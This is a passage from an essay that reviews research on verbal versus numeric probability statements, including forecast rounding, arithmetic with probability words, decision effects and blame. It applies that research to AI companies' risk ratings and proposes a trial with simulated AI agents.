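An official lexicon replaces the assessor's number with a word that covers a band of numbers, so some information is lost even if every reader knows the lexicon. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project, on 380 questions about world politics. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal bands, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83%.

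The table shows how much worse the scores became, first on average across questions and then for the median question.

| Forecasts rounded to | Everyone, average | Everyone, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current US intelligence lexicon | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40% | 10% |
| Three equal bands | 12% | 7.3% | 236% | 55% |
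| Two equal bands | 31% | 22% | 562% | 142% |

Replacing numeric forecasts with the terms in the US lexicon hardly reduces ordinary forecasters' accuracy. A three-step scale, such as low, medium and high, reduces it noticeably more, and the best forecasters lose the most accuracy under every system.

For superforecasters, the medians are a better guide than the averages, which exaggerate the effect of rounding. Their average score was 0.093, and an increase of 562% would take it to 0.62. But with two bands, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, so the worst possible score is 0.56. The 562% must therefore be an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, and easy questions can dominate that average. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounded to 17%, it scores 0.028, which is 278 times as much, although both scores are good.

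AI risk ratings mostly concern low probabilities, and in that range the effect of rounding in the study depended heavily on who made the forecast. Rounding every forecast below about 14% to 7% made superforecasters' scores 32% worse on the median question. For forecasters as a whole, it made the median score very slightly better, so the detail in their low estimates was worth little. A company therefore has good reason to distinguish 1% from 4% in what it publishes if the estimate comes from people with a strong record on similar questions. Without such a record, the difference may mean nothing. The study provides little evidence about rarer or more distant events, because people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed.

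The skill also seems to be learnable. The project's hour of training and its online teams both helped, while education and skill with numbers only weakly predicted how many levels of probability a forecaster could distinguish. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11.

These figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost in practice when words replace numbers, because the researchers assumed that every reader would interpret a word as the middle of its official band. But a less accurate estimate leads to a worse decision only if it moves the reader across a threshold. For the safeguard, the threshold is 5%, which is also the border in the US lexicon between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", so a manager who knew the lexicon would need only the phrase. The climate panel's "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, so it would be useless for this decision. If the price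 of the safeguard rose to 100, the threshold would be 10%, which is inside the US band for "very unlikely", and the US phrase would no longer be enough. A number works for every reader, whereas assessors can't draw bands that suit all readers because their costs differ.

### Calculating with words

Many decisions depend on several probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the office agent finds a stray password at a customer's office, and a 25% chance that it exposes records if it does. The overall chance of exposure is 10%, so the safeguard is worth buying. Under the US lexicon, both steps are "unlikely". A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20%, as the typical person in Kucharski's quiz did, would calculate a 4% chance of exposure and decide not to buy the safeguard.

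Many readers would not calculate at all. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Participants given single numbers, such as 0.75, were more accurate and more consistent than those given words. The same was true of intelligence analysts, and the advantage remained when the researchers accounted for calculator use. This was partly because people given single numbers were more likely to work out the answer in their heads, while people given words more often guessed.

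The last experiment added numeric ranges, such as "0.70 to 0.80", which were no better than words for arithmetic. This is a problem for risk reports because they often need ranges. Multiplying four ranges of 0.70 to 0.80 means doing the calculation twice, once for each end, to get 0.24 to 0.41, and few readers will bother. This is another reason to print a best guess with every range. The report should also multiply the ranges for readers wherever they are likely to need the result.

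*Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky, 2019) reports that people usually average numeric forecasts but treat verbal ones as if they added up. When several advisers each call an event "likely", people conclude that it is "very likely". This difference also affected consumers' decisions.

When two advisers agree, it can be right either to adopt their shared forecast or to move to a more extreme one, depending on whether their evidence overlaps. Suppose an event initially has a 50% chance, and two advisers with entirely separate evidence each arrive at 70%. Each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined evidence justifies about 84%. If both saw the same evidence, the answer is still 70%. But people seem to choose between the two methods based on whether the forecasts are in words or numbers, not on whether the evidence overlaps. When a company calls a risk "unlikely"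 and an outside reviewer who read the same internal report agrees, the reader has little reason to change this to "very unlikely".

### How numbers change support for risky action

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers make a guess look like a measurement. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this worry is right, we would expect decision makers who see numbers to be too willing to act.

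Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how numeric probabilities affect decisions among 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and among online volunteers. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or military aid to local forces, with the probabilities randomly given in words or percentages. They then rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales. In one version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at the site, and if they were, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to rescue them alive.

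| Participants | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numeric |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online volunteers, three scenarios | −0.45 |

Seeing numbers made two of the three groups clearly more cautious overall and made no group more eager to act. Participants who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information. In the group of 199 officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. If people simply gave numbers more weight, numbers would make good prospects look better and bad ones look worse. The researchers checked for this pattern and did not find it.

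These results favor numbers, but some of the caution may have arisen because the percentages were worse news than the words. Friedman and colleagues took the percentages from an official lexicon, and people usually read the words as more extreme than that. In Mosteller and Youtz's averages, "likely" means 69%, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. A reader with those meanings in mind would put the chance of a successful rescue at about 59% (0.69 × 0.85), compared with 52% for someone who saw the numbers. The difference was larger for the danger to civilians, which was "unlikely" in the verbal version and 35% in the numeric version. Someone who supported the raid less after reading 35% may have been responding to the higher risk rather than to the format.

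The experiment also can't show whether the more cautious group made better decisions, because nobody can say whether the imaginary raid was a good idea. Friedman and colleagues say that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right, and that the caution may reflect either more careful thought or a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

That distinction matters for AI because the proposed action may be releasing a model or holding one back. If numeric statements make people reluctant to take any proposed action, they could reduce support for both a risky release and an expensive safeguard.

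*Verbal and Numeric Eyewitness Confidence Differentially Affect Decision-Making* (Pennekamp, 2025) reports that mock jurors convicted more often when they received an eyewitness's confidence in words than when they received it as a number. Pennekamp suggests that jurors can interpret words to fit the witness's identification. A manager who wants to release a model could similarly interpret "low" in a way that supports release.

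### How numbers change the assessor's judgment

Requiring numbers also affects the people who write the ratings. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials and online volunteers 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some had to answer in percentages, and others had to choose one of seven probability words. The researchers translated the words into numbers, put both sets of answers on the same coarse scale, and scored them.

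The officials who wrote percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the volunteers' scores were 11% worse. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers translated the words into numbers. With Mosteller and Youtz's averages, it shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for volunteers. Overconfidence caused the gap. The estimates of officials who wrote percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words.

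The researchers suggest that anchoring might explain this. When giving a number, an assessor who feels nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 95%, but the same person might choose the phrase "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80% in the US lexicon.

This need not contradict the rounding study, in which coarser forecasts were less accurate. Everyone in that study used numbers, so it can't show whether using numbers changed what people thought. Many of its forecasters also had training, and all had an incentive to do well over months of scored forecasts. In the survey of officials and volunteers, the weakest participants accounted for much of the gap between words and numbers. People who scored better than their group's median showed no clear difference between the two.

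A company that asks its whole staff for percentages in a quick survey may therefore get worse judgments than if it had offered seven phrases. It would do better to train and score its assessors first. Even brief training helps, as the two-minute text in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* did. Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue in *Words or numbers* that training and practice can also reduce two other problems with numbers, which are that they are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them. Training does much less for words, since their vagueness is part of ordinary language. This argument is persuasive for professionals but less so for the public, whom no company can train.

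Anchoring could affect reviewers too. If a company publishes an estimate of 1%, an outsider who would have said 10% may settle on 3%. None of the experiments described here tested this by giving people a published estimate and then asking for their own. Reviewers can easily guard against the risk by writing down an estimate before they see the company's.

### Whether decision makers use stated confidence

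Suppose the assessor's estimate for the harm is 4%, just below the threshold for buying the safeguard. Another month of tests would move the estimate to 1% with a probability of two in three, or to 10% with a probability of one in three. If the company can wait safely, waiting is clearly better:

Decide now: decline the safeguard, expected cost 40

Wait: (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 50) ≈ 23

If no test could change the 4% estimate, waiting would have no benefit. Telling managers how much the estimate might change can therefore improve their decision, but only if they take it into account.

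Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this with 223 officials at the US National War College. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Every scenario gave a numeric probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound. It then described the three parts of confidence in words: whether the analysts had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, whether they disagreed minimally or significantly, and whether they believed further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Each of these four statements had two versions, so every scenario had 16 possible forms, which the researchers assigned at random.

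Each of the three parts of confidence separately influenced how the officials judged the decisions, even though the ideas are abstract and the officials had read only a paragraph about them. In a second experiment, 1,000 online volunteers without special training could tell the three parts apart when making their own political forecasts. A single label such as "low confidence" therefore discards distinctions that both readers and assessors can use.

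But every official received some statement about confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding such a statement to a report without one would change decisions. It also doesn't show whether officials gave the statements the right weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against treating the size of the effects as realistic, since a survey can't reproduce the pressures of a real decision. For example, a manager with a release date next week may read "further testing could change this estimate" and release the model anyway.

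### Credit and blame after the event

Assessors may avoid numbers because they fear blame. If a company publishes an estimate of 5% and the harm occurs, critics can quote the figure. Vague words are easier to defend afterwards. Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* describes them as a face-saving way to express uncertainty.

Collins and Mandel tested how people credit or blame a forecaster who states a probability in words or as a number, in two experiments with 258 and 601 Canadians and Americans. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser gave a low or high probability of a large rise, in one of the two formats. The low probability was either "unlikely" or about a 20% chance (25% in the second experiment). Participants then imagined following the forecast and learning what the stock did. They rated how accurate the forecast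 was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score. The table gives the differences in this score in standard deviations.

| Forecast and outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability, but the stock rose | Numbers ahead by 0.96 | Numbers ahead by 0.80 |
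| Low probability, and the stock fell | Words ahead by 0.80 | Words ahead by 0.46 |
| High probability, either outcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Fear of blame is therefore a poor reason to avoid numbers. Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark found only an advantage to using numbers, because they tested only forecasts that turned out badly.

Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to the advice that people read into a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance of rising" could be a warning or a tip. If the stock then rises, the adviser who said "unlikely" looks worse. Participants could pick up this advice even when they misunderstood the probability. In the second experiment, they took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance on average, yet found the recommendation it implied clearer than the probability.

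An adviser's credibility depended mainly on whether their clear advice turned out right. Once the researchers controlled for that, the error in the adviser's probability had almost no correlation with credibility. An AI company's reputation for good risk ratings may likewise depend on whether people took its "low" to mean "go ahead" and nothing went wrong afterwards.

In other experiments with an imaginary financial expert, the format of a low-probability forecast changed people's decisions as well as their impressions. People took the verbal version more pessimistically than the numeric one, inferred a recommendation from it, and followed that recommendation. Implied advice could help a busy manager who mainly wants to know what to do, but the right recommendation depends on costs. At a 4% risk, a company should decline the safeguard if it costs 50 and buy it if it costs 30. An assessor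 who doesn't know the price can't give sound advice, and so should avoid words that imply a recommendation.

Numbers can also influence how readers perceive a risk. "A 4% chance of a catastrophe" directs attention to the catastrophe, as "a small chance" does, so a company that switches from "very unlikely" to a number may seem to be reporting a greater danger even though its estimate has not changed. It can reduce this problem by publishing numeric estimates for its earlier models at the same time.

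### A trial with AI risk ratings

The experiments described here involved military operations, political questions, court cases and stocks. None used a rating of an AI model or compared decisions with a known right answer. A trial could do both at moderate cost.

Participants would play the manager in the safeguard example. They would read short reports on simulated AI agents and choose whether to release each agent as it is, buy the safeguard, or pay a small fee for another round of tests before deciding. The researchers would program the agents, so they would know each agent's true probability of causing harm and could calculate the best choice. They would score choices by expected cost so that luck doesn't reward a bad decision. For example, if an agent has an 8% chance of causing the harm, releasing it without the safeguard has an expected cost of 80. Buying the safeguard costs 50, so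 a participant who releases the agent as it is would lose 30.

The reports would give the probability in one of three formats, assigned at random:

- "The risk is low."
- "The risk is low (1–10%)."
- "We estimate an 8% chance of harm (range 1–10%)."

Half of the reports in each format would add a sentence about confidence, such as "Another month of testing could change this estimate substantially." The resulting six groups would let the researchers measure the effect of the confidence sentence separately from that of the number. Shading or color could be another format, though not the most promising one. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets judged probabilities from shades of gray no better than from words.

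The trial should measure understanding, use and choice separately. After each report, participants would write down the probability they think the assessor meant, combine it with a second probability, and then make their choice. If a group reads the numbers correctly but still chooses badly, the researchers would know that the problem lies in how participants do the arithmetic or weigh the consequences.

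The price of the safeguard should vary from report to report, so that no format does better just because one of its boundaries happens to match the threshold. The default should also vary, so that in half of the cases the agent would be released unless the participant stops it, and in the other half it would stay in testing unless the participant approves it. Varying the default would show whether numbers make people more careful about harm or just more reluctant to act.

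To avoid the ambiguity in the hostage experiment, the researchers should first ask a separate group what "low" means to them. Suppose the typical answer is 3%. The trial would then include an extra group that reads "3%" in place of "low". If that group chooses as the "low" group does, but the group that reads "8%" chooses differently, the difference comes from how people interpret "low" rather than from the use of a number.

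A trial that tests only readers would favor numbers, because it would leave out the overconfidence that numbers can cause in assessors. A second stage should therefore have real assessors examine the simulated agents' test records. Half would write their ratings in words and half in numbers, and other participants would make decisions based on those ratings. The overall quality of the decisions would reflect both the assessors' mistakes and the readers'.

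A study in which each participant makes one decision would need about 356 people per group to detect a rise in correct choices from 60% to 70%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of a false alarm. Six groups would need just over 2,100 people, which is feasible online. Few organizations could recruit that many regulators or AI company staff, but each person could judge 20 or 30 reports, which would reduce the number needed.

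Experiments with simulated agents lack the commercial pressure of a real release. Researchers could add some by paying participants a bonus for each agent they release quickly and deducting the cost of any harm. An AI company could also run a simple version on its real reports by giving its reviewers the same findings in different formats and recording which safeguards they recommend. This would show whether the choice of a word or a number changes the recommendations, but not which reviewers were right, because nobody would know the true risk.
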